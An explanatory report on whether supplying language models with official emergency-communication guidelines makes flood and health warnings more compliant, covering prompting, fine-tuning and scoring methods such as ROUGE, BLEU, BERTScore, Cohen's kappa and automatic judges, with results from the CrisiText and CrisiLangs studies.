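# Giving language models official guidelines: does it make emergency and health messages comply?

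## What are official communication guidelines, and how can a language model be given them?

Official guidelines are written rules from an agency, standards body or professional society for the content or wording of messages to the public. They cover messages such as flood warnings, patient leaflets and vaccine notices. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft these messages in seconds. Several working warning systems already use them for translation, according to the review *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*. Compliance is how closely a model's output follows the rules in a named guideline, judged rule by rule or as a whole. This report examines whether giving a model the rules improves its compliance.

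Take an invented case. It is 6:40 in the evening and the Alder River has come over its banks in Millbrook, a town in Harlow County. Water is running fast along River Street and into a neighbourhood called Eastside, and forecasters expect it to stay high until eleven. The county's emergency office could send a full warning:

> Harlow County Emergency Management: FLOOD in Millbrook. The Alder River is overflowing. Fast-moving water may trap people and cars on River Street and in Eastside. Move to higher ground NOW. DO NOT walk or drive through flood water. Stay off bridges. Flooding expected until 11:00 PM tonight.

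Or it could send a clipped one:

> FLASH FLD WRNG in effect for Harlow Co til 2300. Extreme danger! Take precautions. -HCEM

### The channel and its limits

Either text could go out as a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), a message sent to mobile phones in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the system, which has run since 2012. According to the FCC's consumer guide, *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*, authorised officials write the alert, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) relays it to participating phone carriers, and the carriers send it to compatible phones in the affected area without users having to sign up.

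Alerts were originally limited to 90 characters. In 2016 the FCC told carriers to raise the limit to 360 on 4G and later networks. *Alerting under Imminent Threat* (Kuligowski and Kimball, 2018), guidance written for the US standards institute NIST, describes this change. The longer format arrived in 2019. FEMA tells authorities that they must still send a 90-character version, for people on older networks, and that they may add a 360-character one.

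The full warning above is 292 characters long and the clipped one is 88. This 82-character warning is far more useful to someone in Eastside than the clipped one: "Harlow County: FLOOD in Eastside Millbrook until 11 PM. Move to higher ground NOW." It leaves out the full warning's street name, consequences and driving advice.

Lawmakers and regulators have mostly worked on how alerts are delivered. The Mystic Alerts Act, which became law in October 2026 after the deadly Texas flood of 2025, is meant to carry alerts to rural areas by satellite, as D'Attaray (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Mystic Alerts Act Into Law After Deadly 2025 Texas Flood*. The FCC has also been asking how to make alerts more effective, and McLane (2026) summarised its many questions in *From the Commission, WEA Questions and Other Matters*. But the FCC's rules bind carriers and broadcasters, not the officials who write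 the alerts, and no national standard for the wording exists, as Sutton (2025) told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*. The guidelines discussed below are therefore expert advice, and a county that sends the clipped warning breaks no federal rule on content.

### What experts want a warning to contain

The core advice is to include five elements in a message: source, hazard, location, guidance and time. This list comes from 1990 work by the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, and nearly every later guideline repeats it. "Hazard" includes the consequences for people, and "guidance" means what people should do to stay safe.

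| Element | Full warning | Clipped warning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Harlow County Emergency Management, at the start | "HCEM", at the end |
| Hazard | Flood; fast water may trap people and cars | "FLASH FLD WRNG", no consequences |
| Location | Millbrook, River Street, Eastside | "Harlow Co" |
| Guidance | Higher ground; no walking or driving through water; stay off bridges | "Take precautions" |
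| Time | "NOW"; until 11:00 PM tonight | "til 2300" |

A generous reader could tick all five boxes for the clipped warning too, which gives some idea of why compliance is awkward to score.

The elements leave open how to word them. For that, the usual authority is Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, who combined a review of the research with the views of a panel of 17 practitioners and other experts. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), in *CrisiText*, a large dataset of machine-written warnings, boiled that guidance down to five goals:

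- Increase attention. Give current information and the source, use imperatives, and put some words in capitals.
- Increase comprehension. Avoid jargon and abbreviations, and name the threat and the place so that nobody has to interpret them.
- Ensure believability. Name a source people know, early in the message, and don't send alerts too often.
- Enhance clarity. Use unambiguous action phrases and words that convey how serious the event is.
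- Trigger protective action. Say specifically what to do, so that people don't lose time looking for instructions elsewhere.

None of this specifies what people should do in a flood. FEMA's public website, Ready.gov, has a page of instructions for each hazard. *Floods* tells people under a flood warning to find safe shelter right away, to keep out of flood water on foot or by car, and to stay off bridges over fast-moving water, because six inches of moving water can knock a person down and a foot can sweep a vehicle away. A separate section lists evacuating and moving to higher ground as actions that depend on the type of flooding. FEMA wrote these pages for households, and they also cover preparation weeks ahead, so someone has to cut them down before using them for a warning.

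*The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) comes closer to finished text. It draws on 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas, which were broken into statements. Fifteen hazard specialists checked the statements for accuracy, and communication experts then reviewed the language. "Stay away from sick people" was dropped because a reviewer thought it could stigmatise. The lexicon covers 48 hazards with 93 statements of impact and 112 protective actions, many with bracketed slots for the place and time. A writer in Harlow County could assemble most of an alert by choosing statements and filling in the slots.

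There is some evidence that this improves how people perceive the messages. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes an experiment in which 973 New Yorkers each read a message about one of five hazards. The message was either an incomplete ordinary one, a complete ordinary one, or one built from the Lexicon. The Lexicon messages improved understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could protect themselves, but not their sense that the threat applied to them or their ability to decide what to do. Like most research in this field, the experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether compliant warnings lead more people to evacuate.

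The guidelines also conflict in places, so no message can satisfy all of them. This matters when someone gives them to a language model and scores its compliance. For a 90-character alert, Kuligowski and Kimball put guidance straight after the source. Sutton, Olson and Waugh put it last in messages of 90 to 280 characters, and before the time information only in messages that reach 360. The five goals, as Gonella and colleagues word them, rule out external links, while the template in Sutton's slides ends with a web address for more information.

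### How often people manage it

Human-written alerts are a low standard for comparison because few are complete. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of 6,080 alerts, a little over 500, had all five elements. Writers left out the source and the time far more often than the hazard, location or guidance. The 360-character alerts were more often complete than the 90-character ones.

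That percentage covers WEAs that alerting authorities sent between 2012 and 2022, and for most of those years alerts were limited to 90 characters. These alerts are also a fraction of the total. The FCC counts nearly 96,000 uses of the system since launch, although that figure includes uses after 2022. The percentage measures only whether each element was present, so an alert with a source, a place, a time and bad advice could count as complete. A model that reliably includes all five elements would therefore beat the historical record on completeness, but its alerts might still not warn people well.

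### Rules on form, content and judgement

It helps to separate what the rules govern, because a model can be good at one part and poor at another.

Rules on form cover length, order and wording. They limit a message to 360 characters, put the source first and ban abbreviations. A program can check most of these without information about the hazard, and the clipped warning fails because it contains "FLD", "WRNG" and "HCEM". Rules on content mainly cover which protective action to recommend, so checking them requires knowing the right action for the hazard. For example, "Go down to the basement" is short, clear and imperative, but could kill someone who followed it during the flood in Eastside.

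Rules on judgement require a balance, typically a message that is urgent without causing panic. Experts and those who interpret their guidance disagree about which words are suitable. Kuligowski and Kimball suggest phrases like "imminent danger" and "critical" to convey seriousness. When Gonella and colleagues turned the expert guidance into instructions for a model, they told it to avoid words that may cause panic, including "dangerous" and "extreme". Yet the model flood alert in PreventionWeb's *key elements of effective warnings*, a page of advice for people who write warnings, contains the phrase "dangerous flooding". Whether the county may call the Alder River dangerous therefore depends on which document its model is given.

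### Getting the rules into a model

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, about four characters of English on average, so the full Millbrook warning is perhaps 70 or 80 tokens. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing: the request, the facts of the event and any guidelines.

The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer. Leading models can fit whole handbooks, but a small model trained with limited resources may not. Gonella and colleagues capped their training texts at 512 tokens for the basic set-up and at about 2,000 when they added guidelines or earlier messages. They cut longer texts from the beginning, where the guidelines were, to keep the description of the event at the end.

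Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability of picking it is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *T* is near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token. *CrisiText* uses a temperature of 1, so the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and the same prompt can produce a good warning on one run and a mediocre one on the next.

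The simplest way to supply guidelines is to paste them into the prompt. The county could put Ready.gov's flood instructions above the facts about the Alder River and ask for an alert. The guideline text affects the model's next-token probabilities for that request but doesn't change the model itself. This works with any off-the-shelf model, meaning one used as released with no further training on the task. If FEMA revises its advice, the county can paste in the new version the same day.

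Retrieval suits guidelines that are too long to paste whole, or mostly irrelevant to the case at hand. Software searches the document for passages that match the request and inserts only those. Someone writing about Millbrook needs the Lexicon's advice on floods, not its advice on blizzards. However, the search can return the wrong passage, such as the entry for a dam failure, and the model may then follow it.

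Fine-tuning means training a released model further on examples of the task. The model can learn to follow guidelines without ever seeing them, from thousands of messages that comply. Gonella and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write about 100,000 warnings with tone rules and FEMA instructions in its prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on those warnings. A fine-tuned model can also learn mistakes in the examples, and two crisis-communication experts who read 1,000 of the warnings found wrong advice in five of them. When the official advice changes, someone has to make new examples and train the model again.

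A developer can combine these routes by fine-tuning a model on examples that each include the relevant guideline text, to train it to use that text, and then supplying the text again when the model is in use. *CrisiText* includes versions of this approach.

### Isolating the effect of the guidelines

Readers can't tell from a compliant warning alone whether the model took its advice from the guidelines it was given or from its training data. Ready.gov is public and its slogans are repeated across the internet, so a model trained on web text has very probably absorbed them already. Asked for a flood warning without any guidelines, it will likely tell people not to drive through the water. The experts who checked *CrisiText* found 19 messages about hurricanes and tornadoes in which GPT-4o-mini had added a correct piece of advice that was not in the FEMA text it had received.

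The test therefore has to use the same model, events and temperature both with the guideline text in the prompt (the with-guidelines condition) and without it (the plain condition). It also needs enough events for random variation in sampling to average out. Other comparisons mix several causes. Comparing a model given guidelines with the 8.5% for human writers also compares a machine with officials working in the middle of an emergency, often limited to 90 characters. Comparing a new model given guidelines with an older one without them mostly measures a year of progress in AI.

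Even a clean comparison of models with and without guidelines depends on what guidance the "without" condition still includes. The plain prompt in *CrisiText* already asks for a suggestion of protective action and sets a limit of 300 characters. The fine-tuned models are a bigger problem because they all learned from warnings that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given FEMA's instructions, and removing the instructions from the prompt doesn't remove their influence on training. If these models score about the same in both conditions, the guidelines may be useless, or the models may have already learned them in training.

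## How is compliance with guidelines measured?

Comparing a model with and without guidelines requires a score for each message, but guidelines rarely include a scoring method. Someone first has to turn a document written for trained officials into rules that a person or a program can apply, then choose how to score messages against those rules. Much of the guidance can be lost when the document is turned into rules.

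### From document to rules

Experts usually want more than the presence of an element. According to Sutton's slides, a warning should describe the location by familiar landmarks and known boundaries, come from a local and trusted source, and give a time for both the hazard and when people should start to act. Checklists tend to reduce these to "names a location", "names a source" and "gives a time". A program can check that the Millbrook warning contains the words "Harlow County Emergency Management", but not whether people in Eastside trust that office.

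Rules can also vanish or turn into their opposites. In *CrisiText* this happened between the summary that Gonella and colleagues made of Sutton and Kuligowski's guidance and the prompt they gave GPT-4o-mini:

| | Expert guidance, as summarised | Prompt for writing the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Recognisable, and early in the message | No requirement |
| Time | Include it | No requirement |
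| Seriousness | Use words that describe it, because they increase urgency | Avoid words that may cause panic, such as "dangerous" and "extreme" |
| Threat and location | Identify them clearly | Make them clear in every message |
| Protective action | State it clearly and specifically | Offer suggestions taken from FEMA's text |

GPT-4o-mini often had no current time to report, because an earlier prompt, which turned archived alerts into lists of events, instructed the model to mention times only for future events. The equivalent prompt for violent attacks removed all dates and hours.

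A message can therefore obey the prompt and break the guidance:

> Flooding is affecting River Street and Eastside in Millbrook. Please move to higher ground and avoid walking or driving through flood water.

This message follows the prompt because it includes a place, a threat and sound advice, is well under 300 characters, and isn't alarming. But it wouldn't satisfy the experts, because it leaves out the sender, how long the flood will last, and any sense that the water could kill someone. Adding "DANGEROUS" to the full Millbrook warning would satisfy the experts but break the prompt.

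An official could add the sender and the time before sending, so the omissions may do little harm in practice. They matter more for measurement, because the messages written from this prompt became the references against which *CrisiText* scores other outputs. Gonella and colleagues print six of these references as examples. None of the six names a sender, and three don't name a place, although the prompt required one in every message. A reference message therefore isn't necessarily compliant, though six examples are too few to establish how common this is in the whole dataset.

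### Checklists

The most direct measure is a list of yes/no questions. The score is the share of applicable rules that a message meets.

Health agencies have published several such lists. In *A health literacy analysis of the consumer-oriented COVID-19 information*, Mani, Ottosen and colleagues (2021) applied two of them to 42 web pages, infographics and videos from ten US state health departments. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for printed material has 17 items on whether people can understand the material and seven on whether they would know what to do, with a usual benchmark of 70%. The Clear Communication Index, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has 20 items, or 13 for short and spoken material, and a pass mark of 90 out of 100. The materials averaged 89% for understandability on the first tool and 78 on the second. Most of them passed the first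 test and failed the second, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

Both tools weight every item equally. A web page that meets 19 of the Index's 20 items scores 95 and passes, whichever item it fails. One item requires only that the material recommend a behaviour, and all 42 materials did.

Measured compliance also depends on whether researchers report the average share of rules met or the share of messages that meet all of them. If every alert lacked exactly one of the five elements, average compliance would be 80%, but no alert would be complete. PreventionWeb's *Disaster warning messages* describes a study of Brazilian alerts in which nearly all named a source and a hazard, but only 1.83% were complete.

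Programs can apply some checks without help. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

It is poorly suited to alerts. Mani and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 100 words because the result may be invalid, and the full Millbrook warning is 47 words long.

Checklists work well for rules on form. They can also cover rules on content if the list names the right action for the hazard and the scorer can recognise that action when it is worded differently. They work poorly for rules that require judgement, such as "urgent without causing panic", because the answer to each yes/no question would still depend on someone's opinion.

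### Expert ratings and Cohen's kappa

A rating scale records an expert's opinion openly, as a number, perhaps from 1 to 5, for the whole message or for one quality such as clarity. It can cover rules of every kind, including those that call for judgement, as long as the expert knows the right advice and notices when it is missing. But the number alone doesn't show which rule a message broke. A well-worded flood warning that wrongly sends people to the basement might still get a 3 overall, which is a reason to rate advice and wording separately.

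Ratings are only useful if another expert would give similar ones. Simple agreement, the share of messages on which two raters concur, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the share of messages that the first rater puts in a category by the share that the second rater puts there, then adding up the products over all categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

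Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 warnings and agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. If each had approved only 50 and they still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.72. The same 86% agreement is weak evidence of reliable ratings in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. Since good models break few rules, many studies of compliance will resemble the first case.

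Mani and colleagues' two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.94 on both checklists before discussing their differences. In *CrisiText*, crowd workers and an automatic judge agreed on 83.33% of choices, with a kappa of 0.65, which implies that they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. For scales such as 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, because the basic version treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5.

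### Pairwise preference

People often find it easier to say which of two messages is better than to score each one. Comparing messages in pairs gives a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one kind of message wins. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

Gonella and colleagues checked their reference messages with pairwise comparisons. Each pair contained a reference message and a version that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include sensational language, flawed advice or both. Raters saw FEMA's instructions, then chose one message for clear wording that caused the least panic and one for adherence to FEMA's text. Four crowd workers judged each of 30 pairs and two experts judged 50 messages each, for a total of 220 choices. Raters chose the reference messages 94% of the time on tone and 89% of the time on instructions.

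A win rate depends heavily on what the messages are compared with. One of the spoiled messages, about saturated ground in western Washington, suggested soaking up the water around the home with towels, and a message could be better than that and still be unfit to send. The raters also couldn't penalise a fault that both messages shared, so if neither named a sender, the omission couldn't affect the result.

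Letting raters reject every message helps show when none is acceptable. For *CrisiLangs*, a version of the dataset in five languages, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) showed native speakers three candidate messages at a time and let them leave an item blank if none was acceptable. In one condition, the Bulgarian rater left 13 of 50 events blank, which a forced choice would have recorded as 13 preferences.

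A rater's preference between two messages can reflect a rule on form, content or judgement if the messages differ on that rule and the rater cares about it. It can't show how many rules the chosen message follows.

### Counting an expert's corrections

Another approach is to have an expert fix the message and count the changes. The usual measure is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, devised for machine translation. A person edits the output as little as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning. A program then finds the smallest number of edits that turns the original output into the corrected version:

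HTER = number of edits / number of words in the reference

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words of any length. In translation, existing reference translations establish the correct meaning, but for a warning the expert has to decide what the guidelines require, so the score depends on how the expert interprets them.

If the reference message is "Move to higher ground now" and a model writes "Move to lower ground now", the expert changes one word, so the HTER is 1/5, or 0.20. "Go uphill immediately" needs no correction and scores 0, so HTER ranks these two outputs correctly. But the same mistake in the 47-word Millbrook warning scores only 1/47, or about 0.02. Snover and colleagues count capitalisation as an edit, so changing "now" to "NOW" adds as much to the score as changing "lower" to "higher". Inserting "Harlow County Emergency Management"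 adds four times as much.

HTER can therefore reflect a breach of any rule that the expert chooses to correct, but it measures how much the expert edited, not how dangerous the breach was. The two experts who reviewed 1,000 *CrisiText* messages made minor edits to 38, with an average HTER of 0.11, or roughly four or five words in a message of typical length. One edit cut "loud explosion" to "explosion". Gonella and colleagues sensibly reported the five messages with wrong advice separately, since an average would have hidden them.

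### Comparing words with a reference message

Expert review is slow and expensive, so most experiments also use scores that a program can compute by comparing the output with a reference message. ROUGE and BLEU are overlap metrics, which count the words and runs of words that the two texts share. A run of *n* words is called an *n*-gram.

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed a family of these scores for summaries. The basic one is the share of the reference's *n*-grams that also appear in the output:

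ROUGE-*n* = matching *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three measure recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, so extra words don't lower the score. Many researchers now report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of the output that matches the reference.

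BLEU starts from precision. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> be the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that appear in the reference, with repeated matches counted only as often as the reference contains them. Then

BLEU = BP × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP is the brevity penalty, without which a model could score well by writing only a few words likely to match the reference. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is smaller than *r*, and 1 otherwise.

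Here are four outputs scored against "Move to higher ground now", ignoring punctuation:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L (recall) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to lower ground now | 4/5 | 2/4 | 4/5 | 0 |
| Go uphill immediately | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/5 | 0 |
| Move to higher ground | 4/5 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.78 |
| Harlow County: Move to higher ground now | 5/5 | 4/4 | 5/5 | 0.61 |

The first output could get someone killed, yet it shares four of the reference's five words and two of its four word pairs. The second is sound advice but shares no words with the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L give the first output the same scores as the third, which only leaves out "now".

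The dangerous output gets a BLEU score of zero only because the text is so short that no three-word sequence survives the change. When "lower" replaces "higher" in the full Millbrook warning, its BLEU score against the original is 0.94. Researchers usually avoid accidental zeros by computing BLEU over a whole test set and adjusting for empty counts.

In the last row, adding the source, as the experts want, lowers BLEU from a perfect 1 to 0.61 because the reference message doesn't include one. When reference messages omit the source, a model that follows the guidelines scores lower on any metric that includes precision.

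The brevity penalty can also make guidelines appear to help. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.2. Its messages averaged 173 characters in the plain condition and 205 with guidelines, while the references averaged 304. BLEU rose from 0.056 to 0.069 with guidelines. When the penalty is removed, it fell from 0.114 to 0.104, so the gain came from longer messages, and the match in wording got slightly worse.

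Software settings can determine the result. By default, a common ROUGE program discards everything except Latin letters and digits. This would have left only about 2% of the Bulgarian reference text and 5% of the Greek, so *CrisiLangs* replaced the part of the program that splits text into words.

Overlap metrics capture some aspects of form, such as length, stock phrases and the order of the parts, when the reference gets these right. They can't measure whether advice is correct, and they reflect rules that require judgement only as far as the reference writer followed them. Several references per event would help, since Lin's method takes the best match among them and one might contain "Go uphill", but *CrisiText* has only one.

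### Comparing meaning with BERTScore

BERTScore tries to give credit for different words with the same meaning. As *BERTScore* (2019) describes the method, a language model turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding sentence. A program then compares every output token with every reference token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction:

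*s*<sub>ij</sub> = (**c**<sub>i</sub> · **r**<sub>j</sub>) / (|**c**<sub>i</sub>| |**r**<sub>j</sub>|)

Here **c**<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of output token *i* and **r**<sub>j</sub> that of reference token *j*. Each token is paired with its closest counterpart in the other text. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a case study on air quality in the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, gives the remaining steps for an output of *m* tokens and a reference of *n*:

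*P* = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub>

*R* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub>

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

BERTScore gives "Go uphill immediately" some credit because "uphill" is close to "higher" and "immediately" is close to "now". But "lower" is also close to "higher", since the two words appear in similar sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that their similarity is 0.8 and the other four words match perfectly. The dangerous output, which says "lower", then scores 4.8/5 = 0.96, and "Go uphill immediately" would almost certainly score less. BERTScore penalizes rewording less than ROUGE or BLEU, but it doesn't reliably detect wrong advice, and it doesn't measure tone separately.

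Every score in the main *CrisiLangs* results falls between 0.865 and 0.925, so a difference of 0.02 is large there. Scores in the main *CrisiText* comparison range from 0.675 to 0.774. The two projects used different language models to produce the embeddings, so the higher *CrisiLangs* scores are not evidence that its messages were better.

### Automatic judges

An automatic judge can use the guideline itself, which ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore never do. The judge is a language model that receives the rules, the facts of the event and one or more messages, then rates the messages or chooses between them. In *CrisiText*, the judge was Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family as the ones under test. It compared two messages at a time, judging tone and instructions in separate runs, and the prompt for instructions included FEMA's text.

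In principle, a judge can assess rules on form, content and judgement, including whether advice such as "Go uphill immediately" is good, but its verdicts need to be tested against those of experts. Even a judge that follows its prompt perfectly applies only the rules in that prompt. The judge's tone prompt in *CrisiText* favoured calm, neutral wording, so a warning of "DANGEROUS flooding" would tend to lose. Neither prompt covered the sender or the time. A judge that answered one question per rule, such as "Does the message name the office that sent it?", could have caught those omissions, but it would need more model calls for each message.

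## Do guidelines in the prompt improve emergency warnings?

On current evidence, guidelines in the prompt make a small off-the-shelf model's warnings longer and fuller, but not clearly better. Adding guidelines to the prompt of a model already fine-tuned on compliant warnings changes very little, and seems to have made the Bulgarian warnings worse. The two main experiments, *CrisiText* and *CrisiLangs*, aren't independent, because the same research group ran both on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. That model dates from 2024 and is weak by today's standards.

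### Building *CrisiText*

Emergency offices usually send more than one warning per emergency, so Gonella and colleagues wanted emergencies that unfold in steps. They took natural hazards from FEMA's archive of alerts from 2012 to 2024, and violent attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, which covers 1970 to 2020. They kept only urgent FEMA alerts of at least moderate severity, up to 2,000 per hazard. Most of the archive's earthquake entries were tests, so they used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to generate 100 fictional earthquakes instead.

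GPT-4o-mini then turned each description into a chain of up to 15 events in order. For Millbrook, the chain might be that the Alder River overflows, water reaches River Street, and forecasters expect flooding until eleven. The researchers checked a small sample of events and judged 82% worth telling the public, 13% optional and 5% out of place in a warning. GPT-4o-mini sometimes filled gaps in the terrorism records with steps it had inferred, so some chains describe things that never happened. The researchers accepted these inferred steps because they didn't need strict factual accuracy.

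In the last step, GPT-4o-mini received a whole chain of events, along with the tone rules and the relevant FEMA instructions, and wrote the warnings for all the events together. The researchers had already cut FEMA's advice on preparing in advance. This step produced 104,454 warnings, averaging 255 characters, for 17,771 emergencies. Of these warnings, 17,003 were about attacks and only 347 were about earthquakes.

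GPT-4o-mini also wrote three deliberately worse versions of each warning, with sensational language, subtly flawed advice or both. The researchers used these versions in the pairwise comparisons and later as bad examples in training.

Experts read 1,000 of the reference messages and found wrong advice in only five. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or 200 to 1,200 warnings in the full dataset. That range is rough because the sample was balanced across types of emergency, not drawn at random.

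But the review can't show that the guidelines produced this quality, because GPT-4o-mini never wrote the same warnings without them. It might have made five mistakes per 1,000 anyway, or fifty. The spoiled versions don't settle this, because their prompts told GPT-4o-mini to be sensational or to include flaws. The raters' strong preference for the reference messages shows only that prompting with guidelines works better than asking for bad warnings.

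### Prompting an off-the-shelf model

Gonella and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B under three conditions. In the first, which had no guidelines, the prompt gave the chain of events and asked for a warning about the last one, with a suggestion, in no more than 300 characters. The second added the tone rules and FEMA's instructions, and the third also added the warnings for earlier events in the same emergency. The researchers ran each condition with and without two sample warnings about the same type of emergency.

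| Prompt | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.248 | 0.048 | 0.686 | 183 |
| Guidelines | 0.304 | 0.060 | 0.618 | 391 |
| Guidelines and earlier warnings | 0.296 | 0.074 | 0.645 | 322 |
| Two samples | 0.299 | 0.085 | 0.692 | 253 |
| Two samples and guidelines | 0.305 | 0.083 | 0.675 | 303 |
| Two samples, guidelines and earlier warnings | 0.299 | 0.088 | 0.672 | 319 |

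The reference messages averaged 264 characters.

Without samples, the guidelines raised the overlap metrics but lowered BERTScore, so these metrics don't show whether the guidelines helped. The researchers' reading of the outputs is more informative. The warnings written without guidelines were very short, often lacked facts or advice, and used alarming words. Those written with guidelines covered the event and the advice more fully, but they read like news reports, ran far too long, and sometimes failed to warn about the current event.

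The average warning written with guidelines was 391 characters long, which broke the limit stated in the prompt and was too long for a 360-character Wireless Emergency Alert. The guidelines therefore improved compliance with rules on content but reduced compliance with rules on form. The warnings would probably have been even longer if the researchers hadn't stopped the model after 128 tokens. One of the hurricane warnings they print breaks off in the middle of a word.

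The tone rules may be part of the problem. The researchers wrote them for GPT-4o-mini, which had to rewrite a numbered list, and gave nearly the same text to Llama, which had to write one warning. Llama's prompt therefore included instructions to "modify each item" and to warn readers of "what is happening live". A small model could easily interpret these as a request for a running news report on the whole chain. If so, a version of the rules better adapted to Llama's task might have worked better, but no one has tested that with this model.

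The model also still made things up with the guidelines. One chain of events described a heatwave in six named counties in Nebraska and Iowa, but the warning written with guidelines was headed "Omaha, NE & Council Bluffs, IA", neither of which the chain mentioned. Another chain reported only a bomb attack at the tax office in Aix-en-Provence, France. The warning placed the office on the Cours Mirabeau and added possible injuries. Inventing a location is a worse fault in a warning than leaving it vague. The tone rules call for precise locations, which plausibly encourages a weak model to invent them, though two examples can't establish that.

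Including two sample warnings in the prompt improved the overlap metrics about as much as the guidelines did, and it kept the length under control. Once the samples were in the prompt, adding guidelines raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.299 to 0.305 and lowered BERTScore. The researchers saw no major difference between the two sets of outputs, though those without guidelines occasionally strayed from the expected format.

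In both sets, the model often wrote about the wrong event, which was a more serious problem. One chain described an attack in Kuqa, China, in which militants detonated explosives and police then arrested two of them. The warning was supposed to cover the arrests, but when given samples and guidelines, the model warned about the explosion. In a real emergency, residents would receive the earlier news again and miss the update.

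The prompt with two samples and guidelines had the highest ROUGE-1 score, so the researchers used it as their baseline for judging fine-tuning. It ranked third of the six prompts on BERTScore.

### Fine-tuning with and without FEMA's instructions

Gonella and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the emergencies, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and kept 10% for testing. "Guidelines" here means FEMA's instructions without the tone rules. The last two columns show how often the automatic judge picked each version's warning as the best of the four, so 25% would mean no preference.

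| Version | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | Judge: tone | Judge: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted baseline | 0.305 | 0.083 | 0.675 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, plain | 0.435 | 0.182 | 0.757 | 27.00% | 22.00% |
| Fine-tuned with FEMA's instructions | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.755 | 24.33% | 24.67% |
| Fine-tuned with earlier warnings | 0.451 | 0.211 | 0.773 | 21.33% | 25.50% |
| Fine-tuned with both | 0.453 | 0.213 | 0.774 | 27.33% | 27.83% |

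Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-1 by 0.130 over the baseline. Adding FEMA's instructions to a fine-tuned model's prompt lowered the score by 0.004, or raised it by 0.002 if the prompt also contained earlier warnings. Each version was trained only once, so these last two differences are too small to mean much.

The judge's choices are almost as even. FEMA's instructions raised the share of wins on instructions by 2.7 percentage points without earlier warnings and by 2.3 points with them. On tone, they lowered the share by 2.7 points in one case and raised it by 6 points in the other. The percentages are consistent with 600 judgements on each question, and even with that many, differences of this size could easily be chance.

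Fine-tuning did make the warnings short enough. Plain fine-tuned warnings averaged 265 characters, and even the longest, at 354, would have fitted into a 360-character alert. The researchers also found them calm and informative, with correct advice, but that doesn't show that they comply with the expert guidance. For the same heatwave, the version trained with FEMA's instructions and earlier warnings told people to expect a heat index of 109 "in your area". It named no county, but neither did the reference message, so the omission couldn't lower its overlap scores.

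Giving the model earlier warnings helped more than giving it the guidelines, but at least part of that gain seems to come from matching their format. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the warnings for an emergency together, so they tend to share a format. For example, one reference message about a fire at a phone mast in Łódź, Poland, opens with a bold heading that begins "Report:". The model given the earlier warnings produced nearly the same heading, and the plain fine-tuned model didn't. Matching the format raises ROUGE and BLEU scores without making anyone safer, although consistency between updates is useful.

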